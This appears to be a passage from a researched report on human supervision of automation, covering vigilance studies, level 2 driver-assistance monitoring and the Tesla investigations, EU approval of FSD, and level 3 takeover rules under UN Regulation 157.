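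Six of the experiments compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose the action. Across these six, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, and the researchers concluded that people should keep some part in choosing actions if a breakdown would be serious. The recommendation is plausible, but the correlation appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, both of which share an author with the meta-analysis.

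Most participants in the 18 experiments were students who had just learned the task. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ from simple systems in kind as well as size. Experienced crews can draw on procedures, colleagues and years of knowledge. They may also have spent years supervising without incident, which no laboratory has reproduced. Findings about cars are mixed too. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some studies found partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

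### One failure in three years

The vigilance experiments that the 2025 review plots together had about 30 signals an hour. Good automation fails far less often. If a system fails at random, on average once in 1,000 hours, a person who supervises it for an hour a day will see a failure about once every 1,000 days, or just under three years. Signals in the experiments were about 30,000 times as frequent per hour of watching.

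The chance of seeing no failure at all in a given number of hours is:

chance of no failure = e^(−hours ÷ 1,000)

For 365 hours this is 69 per cent, so most supervisors would see no failures in their first year. About a third would see none in three years. If the system failed only once in 10,000 hours, 96 per cent would see none in their first year. After a year without failures, a supervisor therefore has little evidence of which of the two systems they have, and is likely to think of either as one that doesn't fail.

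Supervisors also get almost no practice at handling failures. Someone who supervised the system for an hour a day would see about 11 failures in thirty years. If there were ten equally common kinds of failure, they would see each kind about once and have little chance to use what they had learned from it.

Failures that are rare for one supervisor add up across many. A million people using the system for an hour a day would have 1,000 failures a day. If they caught 90 per cent, they would miss 100. If engineers then made the system ten times as reliable, and users relaxed so much that they caught only half the failures, there would be 100 failures a day and users would miss 50. The more automated system can therefore be safer overall even if the lumberjack effect is real.

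### When checking less is reasonable

It makes sense to check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one, since every check takes attention from something else. The right amount is easiest to calculate for a fault that does steady harm until somebody finds it. If checks are T hours apart, a fault lasts T ÷ 2 hours on average before the next check. The total cost per hour is then:

cost = c ÷ T + f × h × T ÷ 2

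Here c is the cost of one check, f is the number of faults per hour, and h is the harm that an undiscovered fault does per hour. The cost is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives:

best interval T = √(2c ÷ (f × h))

The right interval between checks grows with the square root of a machine's reliability, so a machine that is 100 times as reliable justifies an interval only ten times as long. The table is based on the assumption that one check a minute is right for a machine that fails every ten hours.

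| Average time between failures | Average wait at one hour a day | Chance of a year without a failure | Best interval between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10 days | Practically zero | 1 minute |
| 1,000 hours | 2.7 years | 69% | 10 minutes |
| 100,000 hours | 274 years | 99.6% | 1 hour 40 minutes |

On these assumptions, it is sensible to check the 1,000-hour machine every ten minutes, and complacent to check it only once a week because nothing has ever gone wrong. A person on either schedule may miss a fault until it has done some harm, so a late discovery doesn't by itself prove complacency.

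The calculation works for a slow fuel leak but not for a car drifting out of its lane. If a failure turns into a crash within two seconds, a driver who glances at the road every ten seconds will see it in time only about one time in five, even with instant reactions. The driver therefore has to watch almost continuously, however rarely the car fails, which is the kind of watching people did worst in the vigilance experiments.

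### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Shorter watches** have the most direct support. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to pay attention did nothing. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of reactions. Two pilots can take turns watching closely, but a driver alone has nobody to take over. A break restores alertness without changing what the person expects to see, so it may do little for someone who has learned over three years that nothing will happen.

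Mackworth also found that people did better when they were told how they were doing. Outside a laboratory, though, this feedback is possible only if somebody else knows which signals the person missed.

Practice failures would provide both signals and feedback. Airport security services insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. A false weapon delays the screener by a few seconds, but a false steering failure on a motorway could kill someone. Another objection, from Bainbridge, is that operators would stop trusting a computer that appeared to fail more often. She cited a study in which people worked worse with computer help because they still made all the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. To see one failure a month, the supervisor in the example would need about 32 false failures for every real one, and would reasonably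 assume that any given failure was another drill.

Practice in a simulator avoids these problems. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but that operators needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. There is some evidence that experiencing failures during training changes how people use automation later, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included such training.

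**Better displays** can make a fault easier to see, for example by showing the target beside the actual value, but they help only if someone looks at them. Bainbridge noted that operators won't watch a screen if the computer hardly ever fails, and that a computer able to calculate the correct value could usually compare the two and sound an alarm itself. She wanted automation to fail obviously rather than hide a growing fault, as the autopilot on the China Airlines 747 did. But people can get more alarms than they can act on, as the Washington Metro's controllers did. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that the type of display affected how people coped with a breakdown, though it included too few experiments to rule out an effect.

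**Shared tasks** keep the person involved by leaving them part of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) examined intermediate levels of automation for this purpose. The idea fits the results of Endsley and Kiris, but the 1999 experiment supported it less strongly. As the meta-analysis coded the 1999 results, situation awareness improved with more automation, and performance after a breakdown hardly changed. The meta-analysis also found no middle level that kept the benefits of automation without the drawbacks.

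Choosing the route or confirming a manoeuvre keeps a supervisor's attention on what the automation is doing, while unrelated work may draw it away, as the steering and fuel tasks did in the 1993 experiments. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, which would give them practice and keep them aware of its current state. They would probably control it less well than the automation does, so this is worthwhile only if the practice prevents more harm in the rare breakdown than it causes on ordinary days.

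## Driver assistance that needs constant supervision

A driver using a level 2 system gives up the physical work of steering and controlling speed but still has to watch the road, and people are bad at keeping watch when little goes wrong. Airline crews have a similar job, but they train for it, share it between two people and often have minutes to sort out a problem.

Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot mainly follow a lane on a main road. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise also let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, automates the most, since it also handles junctions, traffic lights and city streets. It is still level 2 because the driver must supervise it throughout.

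### How the car stays in its lane

A camera behind the windscreen films the road, and software finds the lane markings in each image. From these it estimates how far the car is from the centre of the lane, the angle between the car and the lane, and how sharply the lane bends ahead. A simple steering rule combines the three:

steering angle = angle needed for the bend + K1 × distance from the centre + K2 × heading error

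Both errors are positive when the car needs to steer further left. Engineers tune K1 and K2. The first term steers the car round the bend, and the second brings it back if it drifts. Without the third, the car would still be pointing across the lane when it reached the centre, so it would overshoot and weave from side to side.

The system controls speed with adaptive cruise control that also slows the car for bends. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the main international rule for level 2 cars, normally limits sideways acceleration to 3 m/s² in lane keeping. Sideways acceleration equals speed squared divided by the radius of the bend, so a car travelling at 108 km/h reaches the limit on a bend with a radius of 300 metres and has to slow down for anything tighter.

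FSD and its rivals rely much more on neural networks, which learn from recordings of driving how to plan a path from camera images. These networks can handle far more situations than a lane-following rule, but engineers find it harder to predict where they will fail.

### Failures that come without a warning

The car can detect some failures itself. If mud covers the camera or the lane markings disappear, the system sounds an alert and returns the steering to the driver. Other failures go undetected. If roadworks have left an old lane marking beside the new one, the software may follow the old one and steer the car towards a barrier. No alert sounds, because the system measures only a small deviation from the line it is following.

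The driver has very little time to notice a car drifting out of its lane. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 80 centimetres to spare on each side. If it points one degree away from the lane's direction at 108 km/h, it moves sideways at about half a metre per second and crosses the line in about a second and a half.

A stationary vehicle in a fast lane is another danger the car may not warn the driver about. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit vehicles standing on motorways at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people. The NTSB initially found that BlueCruise was engaged before both crashes. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with driving under the influence, so the car's limits were only part of the problem there. But NHTSA reported in January 2025 that Ford had designed the system to ignore stationary objects detected at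 long range when the car was travelling at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more. Ford did this to prevent false braking, which also makes designers of automatic emergency braking cautious at high speed. An alert driver can make up for this limit, but only if they know about it or are watching the road anyway.

Regulation 171 allows for limits of this kind. Manufacturers must list the conditions their system cannot handle and say which of these it can detect. For the conditions it cannot detect, they have to convince the approval authority that the system remains safe. UNECE, the UN body that hosts the regulation, also accepts that a system might not follow every country's traffic rules and expects the driver to compensate.

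Recordings from real cars suggest that drivers regularly have to handle failures the car does not detect. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers from level 2 driving. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, the vehicle ahead was visible on video, but the car's recorded signals omitted it, showed it late or did not match it. The recordings don't show which component was at fault, and the carmaker's software may have had information that the recording equipment did not capture.

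### How the car checks on the driver

Early level 2 systems checked the driver only through the steering wheel. A torque sensor in the steering column measures the slight twist from a resting hand. It can miss a hand holding the wheel lightly, and some cars have a touch-sensitive rim instead. Neither sensor measures where the driver is looking.

Newer cars point a camera at the driver's face, often with an infrared lamp so it works at night. Software locates the eyes and head, estimates where the driver is looking, and compares that with the areas a driver needs to watch, such as the road and the mirrors. Regulation 171 requires the car to check both the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver doesn't respond to a warning, the car has to issue stronger ones and eventually stop. The table shows the latest time each step may happen at speeds above 10 km/h under the regulation's original 2024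 text.

| Step | After the driver looks away | After the driver lets go of the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
| Order to take control at once | 13 s | Not specified |
| Car starts to bring itself to a stop | 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s |

At 130 km/h, a car travels 180 metres in the five seconds before it must issue the first request, and 650 metres before it must begin to stop. After more than one such stop, the system must disable itself for the rest of the trip. This sequence is a crude fallback if the driver falls asleep or collapses. It offers much less protection if the car makes a mistake while the driver is looking at a phone, because the mistake may cause a crash before the first request.

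A camera also can't measure what the driver is thinking about. People in the vigilance experiments missed signals even while looking at the display, and UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly detect this kind of inattention. A look back at the road as short as 0.2 seconds can count as renewed attention, although manufacturers must have a way to handle repeated short glances away.

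Many carmakers have fitted monitoring that is weaker than the technology allows. In 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 systems, and Claims Journal reported that 11 of them, including Autopilot and FSD, were rated "poor". IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that many cars didn't properly check whether the driver was watching the road or ready to take control, and many gave reminders that were too late or too weak. Some systems worked even with the seat belt undone.

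Tesla has used a cabin camera as its main monitor since 2024. Its owner's manual warns that the camera check does not work in poor light or when the driver's eyes are hidden, according to Digital Trends. Some drivers also defeat the monitoring on purpose. NBC News found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in Teslas with Autopilot or FSD on, 17 of them posted in 2026, as Tesla Mag (2026) reports. The videos show that monitoring can fail, but not how often. A US congressman wrote to the transport secretary about them, and also objected to a message in some Teslas: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". His objection is reasonable, because the message invites a sleepy driver to switch to a task that is harder to stay awake for.

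### What drivers do after a few weeks

New users tend to be careful, so short experiments may not show how people behave once they trust the car. In a study published in 2020, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for about a month. Ten of them had a Volvo that could centre itself in its lane. By the end of the month, these ten drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was small, but the same people drove the same cars throughout, so differences between drivers can't explain the change.

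IIHS later followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They drove about 12,000 miles with the system on and received 3,858 attention reminders, roughly one every three miles. For about half of the reminders, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but had not moved it enough for the torque sensor to detect. Over the month, drivers learned to respond to the reminders and let far fewer of them escalate, but a driver can nudge the wheel without thinking about the road.

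Surveys show that many owners misunderstand their role. When IIHS questioned about 600 regular users in 2022, 53 per cent of those with Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating the car as self-driving, compared with 42 per cent for Autopilot and 12 per cent for ProPILOT Assist. Users were also more likely to eat or text with the system on, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Many People Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* (2022). The three groups may have differed before they bought their cars, so the design of the systems may not explain the whole gap.

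Design probably matters too. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes how BlueCruise and ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, whereas Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centring the car, which makes small corrections more trouble than they are worth. Letting the driver do some of the steering is a form of the shared control that researchers have proposed for other supervisors, and it adds little burden because the driver can choose whether to steer.

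### What happens when drivers step in

Drivers correct these cars very often. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Carmakers' own systems were in control in about two thirds of the clips. In the rest, the car was running openpilot, software that owners can install themselves. Some of the recordings came from volunteers. People who install or record with such software are probably more interested in it than the average driver, and perhaps more attentive.

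Many takeovers are routine, such as when the driver wants to turn or to stop at a light that the system can't handle. Wang and Zhou removed these by hand and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car was simply following its lane or the vehicle ahead. Where the driver braked or steered, they had usually started before the system switched off (65.6 per cent of cases), though typically by less than a tenth of a second. These drivers were acting on something they had seen or felt, not just responding to the system switching off.

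The danger often kept growing after drivers took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. Among takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

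This sounds worse than it is. Time to collision starts to rise only when:

braking relative to the vehicle ahead > closing speed² ÷ gap

With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a driver must brake at 3.3 m/s² to keep the time to collision from falling. Steady braking at half that rate would just avoid contact, so a driver can be braking adequately while the time to collision is still falling. In the median case, the conflict ended about 2.1 seconds after the system switched off. The rapid approaches in the safety-critical group had smaller margins, and 40 per cent of them came within two seconds of a collision after the takeover.

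The data partly support the third premise of the argument for oversight, because they include thousands of cases in which a supervising driver noticed a problem and acted. But they cover only takeovers, so they omit cases in which the driver should have taken over and didn't. Crash records are a better source for those.

### Whether it prevents crashes

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI, 2019), an affiliate of IIHS that studies insurance claims, reported early evidence that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes. But its 2021 study of BMW, Mini and Nissan cars found no benefit from partial automation beyond that of the crash avoidance features, according to Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer*. CleanTechnica (2024) reports that in Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, collision warning and automatic braking were associated with 8 per cent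 fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. ProPILOT Assist was not associated with any further reduction.

Insurance claims data could hide a real benefit. IIHS notes that the data don't include the type of road or whether the system was on. Drivers use these systems mostly on fast roads, while many claims come from minor bumps in town. If motorway crashes made up a tenth of all claims and a system prevented a tenth of those crashes, total claims would fall by only 1 per cent.

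In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) used police crash reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 to examine whether partial automation prevents crashes. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly lower crash rates than those with only lane departure prevention. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had fewer crashes on motorways and similar roads. But they also had fewer crashes on roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, where drivers would rarely have had the system on. Something else about these cars or their owners may explain the difference on both kinds of road. Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

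This research did not find a benefit, but that does not show that there is none. The cars studied are also old, and none of the research covers the current versions of FSD, which do much more of the driving and are probably better at it. If drivers using these versions watch less carefully, the net effect on safety could be positive or negative.

Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot technology in use in the third quarter of 2025. It reported one per 993,000 miles for Teslas driven without Autopilot technology, and one per 702,000 miles for all cars in the United States. By these figures, Teslas travelled more than six times as far between crashes with the system on.

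Most of that difference could come from where people use it. Suppose a driver has one crash per 3 million miles on motorways and one per 500,000 miles elsewhere, and the system changes neither figure. If 90 per cent of the miles with the system on are motorway miles, against 20 per cent of the rest, the results are:

with the system: 0.9 ÷ 3 + 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5 crashes per million miles

without it: 0.2 ÷ 3 + 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.67 crashes per million miles

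In this example, which uses invented percentages, the system appears to make the car more than three times as safe even though it has no effect on safety. Drivers also tend to switch such systems off in bad weather and difficult traffic, which would make the system look even safer. The national average is also a flawed comparison because it includes older cars without automatic braking and comes from police reports, whereas Tesla uses its own criteria for what counts as a crash.

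Even a fair comparison would measure the car and the driver together. If FSD had few crashes because drivers corrected it every few miles, the record would be good evidence that supervision helps but would give little reason to think the car could drive safely without it.

### The investigations of Tesla

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating why Teslas on Autopilot were hitting stopped emergency vehicles. The investigation covered about 765,000 cars and started with 11 crashes at scenes with warning lights, flares or cones. NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes of various kinds. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle when an attentive driver would have had time to respond. In these cases both the car and the driver supervising it failed. These crashes can't be used to work out how often drivers fail, because successful corrections don't produce crash reports.

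Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. The company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. A software update made the alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver and suspended the steering feature for people who repeatedly ignored warnings. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars had also crashed. A software recall can reach nearly every car within weeks, but Digital Trends points out that this doesn't show whether the fix worked.

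NHTSA then investigated FSD, a separate product. In October 2024 it opened an inquiry into crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, covering 2.88 million cars, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. Nine crashes, one of them fatal, led NHTSA to upgrade the visibility inquiry in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. This stage usually comes before a decision on whether to seek a recall.

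NHTSA's investigation EA26002 is about Tesla's software, which is supposed to detect when glare, dust or something similar has degraded the camera's view and warn the driver. NHTSA said the available data raised concerns that the system may miss poor visibility or warn too late. Drivers may not reliably make up for this, because glare that obscures the camera's view can also dazzle a person, and a driver who can see well has no reason to suspect a problem with the camera.

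Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. When Digital Trends reported the crash, nobody had independently confirmed that FSD was active at impact. If the driver's account is right, both the hazard detection and the driver monitoring failed. But a driver facing blame has an obvious reason to mention the system, and the crash may have little to do with automation if his account is wrong.

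Two other fatal crashes show why the vehicle's data matter. In one, the NTSB confirmed that the driver had overridden FSD (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, July 2026). Drivers need to be able to override the system to correct the car, but this also lets them cause a crash that the system might have avoided.

In the other, a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway in August 2026 and killed the driver of an oncoming car. The police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Tesla's report to NHTSA listed the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged", according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026). Carmakers have to report fatal crashes if a level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the entry doesn't establish whether the driver or the system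 was steering when the car left the road, or why it did.

### Europe's rules and the vote on FSD

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates when problems appear on the road. In Europe an authority has to approve the system first. Regulation 171, the general rule for level 2 systems, came into force in September 2024. It requires driver monitoring, automatic emergency braking and a way for the driver to override the system at any time. It also bars carmakers from misleading customers about what a system can do. UNECE recognizes that drivers are likely to supervise a better system less, although the regulation still depends on their supervision.

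The rule has since become more permissive. In January 2026 UN delegates endorsed changes that let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on elsewhere, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group that opposes the changes. A further proposal from April would let cars omit prompts to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports.

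On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD after more than a year and a half of tests on tracks and public roads. The approval combines Regulation 171 with an exemption for new technology under EU law. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel, even in towns, but must watch the road and be ready to take over immediately. RDW says that correct use contributes to road safety and that the strict monitoring makes the system safer than other driver assistance.

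ETSC replied that no public evidence shows a benefit beyond the crash avoidance systems that EU law already requires, and pointed to the American investigations. RDW says that the European and American versions are not comparable. That weakens ETSC's argument from the investigations, but it also means that Tesla can't use its American mileage to show that the European version is safe.

The European record is short. In June, the Dutch authority said that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents", according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. The Netherlands has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so average Dutch traffic would produce about 0.1 deaths over that distance. That is too few expected deaths to show that the system saves lives, though the record can help rule out a disastrous one.

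Speeding has been a major point of dispute. The original text of Regulation 171 bars systems from letting drivers set a standing margin above the speed limit. Tesla's system let drivers set a margin of up to 50 per cent, and Sweden's transport administration wanted the ability to speed removed before any EU approval. Tesla has since agreed with Germany to cap the margin at 10 per cent. It also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany's transport ministry called the old name misleading. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* that Germany now supports approval across the EU.

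The member states had not voted by 1 December 2026. According to ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026), their technical committee discussed the system in June and October, and the European Commission moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December. Both the agenda for that meeting and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) describe a vote as possible. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the Commission has also confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before it can get EU-wide approval.

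Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The 12 states that already allow the system have 28.6 per cent, and adding Germany brings the total to 47.1 per cent, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). France would add 15.3 per cent but has said it won't authorize the system as it stands. Tesla could still win without France, because Spain and Poland together have about 19 per cent, which would be just enough with Germany's support. A rejection would end the Dutch approval after six months, along with the national approvals based on it, according to Denmark's road authority.

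If the system is approved, somebody will have to monitor it in every country that uses it. In July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse the safety reports from countries that adopt its approval. RDW answered that it would contact the national authorities if a situation arose there. ETSC wants independent investigators to treat crashes involving such systems more like aviation accidents and publish their findings, because cars running the same software share its faults.

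## Taking over when the automation stops or goes wrong

A driver in a level 2 car is supposed to be watching when the automation makes a mistake, but a level 3 driver may be reading email, and an airline pilot may be hours into an uneventful flight. Any of them may have to resume direct control at short notice. This takes six steps: noticing that something is wrong, looking, understanding the situation, deciding, acting, and stabilising the vehicle.

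Suppose a level 3 car is approaching roadworks. The driver hears a chime, looks up from a tablet, and sees cones closing the lane and a lorry alongside. They judge that the lorry is slightly faster and decide to move in behind it. They brake, steer into the new lane, and make small corrections until the car is steady.

The chime makes this a requested takeover, in which the car has already detected that the driver needs to take over. In an unprompted takeover, the person has to notice, without an alert, that the automation is doing the wrong thing. For example, a driver using level 2 automation must notice when the car follows an old lane marking towards a barrier. An autopilot can also disconnect with a loud alarm but no advance warning, so the crew have to fly the aircraft before they know what has gone wrong.

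### How long drivers take

Most experiments measure how long the driver takes to first brake, steer or press a button after a request to take over, or after the hazard begins if there is no request. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

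Much of this variation reflects how much time the drivers had. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. Across all the experiments, the mean was 3.95 seconds when urgency was low and 2.25 seconds when it was high. Drivers who aren't in a hurry sensibly check their mirrors and adjust their seats first, so 2.72 seconds is not the fastest people can take over, and allowing them only that long would not be safe.

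Other differences suggest that some drivers are less ready. In experiments that compared the two directly, people holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer to take over than people who weren't. People were also one second faster the second time they had to take over. Most of the experiments tested each participant more than once, while a real driver might go months before getting a first urgent request. Real times may therefore be longer than the experimental ones, although people may also react faster on a road than in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car.

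An average also hides the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Suppose a group of drivers averages 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and their times have the long tail typical of human reactions (a log-normal distribution). Half of them would respond within 2.7 seconds, but one in a hundred would need more than 8 seconds and about one in 370 more than 10. Even these figures are optimistic, because the published averages leave out people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't show how much time would be safe, since a crash may depend on a very rare case, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

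### Why hands on the wheel come before good control

These experiments measure the time until the driver's first input, which comes before the last of the six steps. Drivers can grab the wheel from practice without knowing what the traffic is doing, but they need several glances to understand it, and they have to watch a car in the mirror for a moment to judge how fast it is approaching. They also have to get used to the steering again. At 130 km/h, a car pointing two degrees off course moves sideways at about 1.3 metres per second.

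Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured this last step in *Transition to manual*, a simulator study of drivers resuming control from a highly automated car. The drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. A car at 130 km/h covers more than 1.2 kilometres in that time. Wandering slightly within a lane leaves less margin if something else happens, though it is not the same as nearly crashing.

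A fast response may even be a bad sign. In several of the studies Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload braked or steered quickly but dangerously hard. One earlier review concluded that a fully distracted driver needed at least 7 seconds to take over, and another that 10 seconds seemed adequate.

The kind of hazard also affects how people take over. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had drivers in a simulator take over for either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle, while talking, doing a memory task or doing nothing else. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres for the pedestrian, probably because a pedestrian may keep moving. The extra tasks had smaller effects on how people controlled the car. This is compatible with the earlier results, in which talking and thinking made no clear difference to takeover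 times but holding a device did.

### What a level 3 car has to do when nobody answers

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the main international rule for level 3 cars. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It covers roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited level 3 driving to 60 km/h, and a version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

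If a collision is imminent, for example because of a sudden obstacle, the regulation requires the car to brake as hard as necessary, or swerve if it can do so safely, without relying on the driver. The car asks the driver to take over when it is about to leave its operating domain or detects a failure. Some of these events are known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the planned route. For others, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, the car must make the request as soon as it detects them.

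The car must keep driving while it waits for the driver to respond. It also switches off any film or email on its built-in screens. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car strengthens the request and eventually performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop. The table shows how far a car travels during this time if it stays at 130 km/h until it starts to brake.

| Time since the request | Distance covered | What happens |
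|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 108 m | The average driver in the experiments has just touched the controls |
| 4 s | 144 m | Latest moment for the car to strengthen the request |
| 10 s | 361 m | Earliest moment for the car to begin stopping, unless it has a severe failure |
| 19 s | 524 m | The car is stationary, after braking at 4 m/s² |

For an event known in advance, the car must signal the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop in time if the driver doesn't respond. At a steady 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres before the event. At 60 km/h the distance is only about 200 metres, which is one reason the first level 3 cars worked only in slow traffic.

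The car also has to check beforehand that the driver could respond to a takeover request. It must detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it gives a warning, followed by a takeover request within 15 seconds. It also requests a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

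Holding the wheel doesn't mean a driver is ready to drive, so when a driver takes hold of it after a request, the regulation lets the car hand over only if it also detects that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver can still force a takeover by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The attentiveness check can't show whether the driver has understood the traffic, and a driver who takes over too early cancels a stop that the car might have carried out safely.

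That stop is a much worse minimal risk condition than an elevator's. The car must head for the safest place it can reach, but if it can't change lanes by itself, it stops in its own lane with the hazard lights on. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, it may begin to stop immediately and may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements, so the driver could get less help than after a minor one.

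### Where people can use level 3 cars

Green Car Congress' *Honda receives type designation for Level 3 automated driving in Japan* (2020) reports that Honda won approval in Japan in November 2020 for a level 3 system for congested expressways. Japanese rules already required the car to keep driving safely until the handover to the driver was complete, and to stop if that was impossible. Audi had planned a similar system for its A8 but shelved it, according to Stumpf's *Honda Launching World's First Production Car With 'Eyes-Off' Self-Driving Tech by Mid-2021* (2020).

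Mercedes-Benz and BMW got as far as offering level 3 systems but have since withdrawn them. BMW's system cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). BMW decided to replace it with a level 2 system in the 7 Series revised in April 2026. On the iX3, the package containing that level 2 system costs €1,450 and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. Mercedes shelved its level 3 system, which worked at up to 95 km/h. It had also offered the system in the United States since late 2023, according to ArenaEV's *Mercedes-Benz pauses US L3 Drive Pilot to focus on new tech*.

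S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW's head of development said the company would return to level 3 if it could make money from it, and that Stellantis shelved its own programme in 2025. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that weak demand was not the only reason for BMW's decision, and that the company had "managed rather than solved" the handover problem.

The commercial explanation is probably sufficient, because few people will pay €6,000 to read email in traffic jams. But the driver has to do more with the level 2 replacement, which can work at 130 km/h with cheaper equipment partly because the driver has to catch failures that the car doesn't detect. Mercedes is moving in the same direction, and in November 2026 it announced German approval for supervised driving from one address to another, according to CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving*.

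China is moving towards level 3 instead. In December 2025 it approved two models, one for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and one for certain fast roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Drivers may look away from the road but may not close their eyes for long or leave the seat (People's Daily, *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*). In February 2026, ordinary customers could book a ride in such a car but not buy one (People's Daily, *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩*). Volkswagen has permission to test a level 3 system in Hefei and hopes to deliver cars with it in the second half of 2027 (UA.News, *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*).

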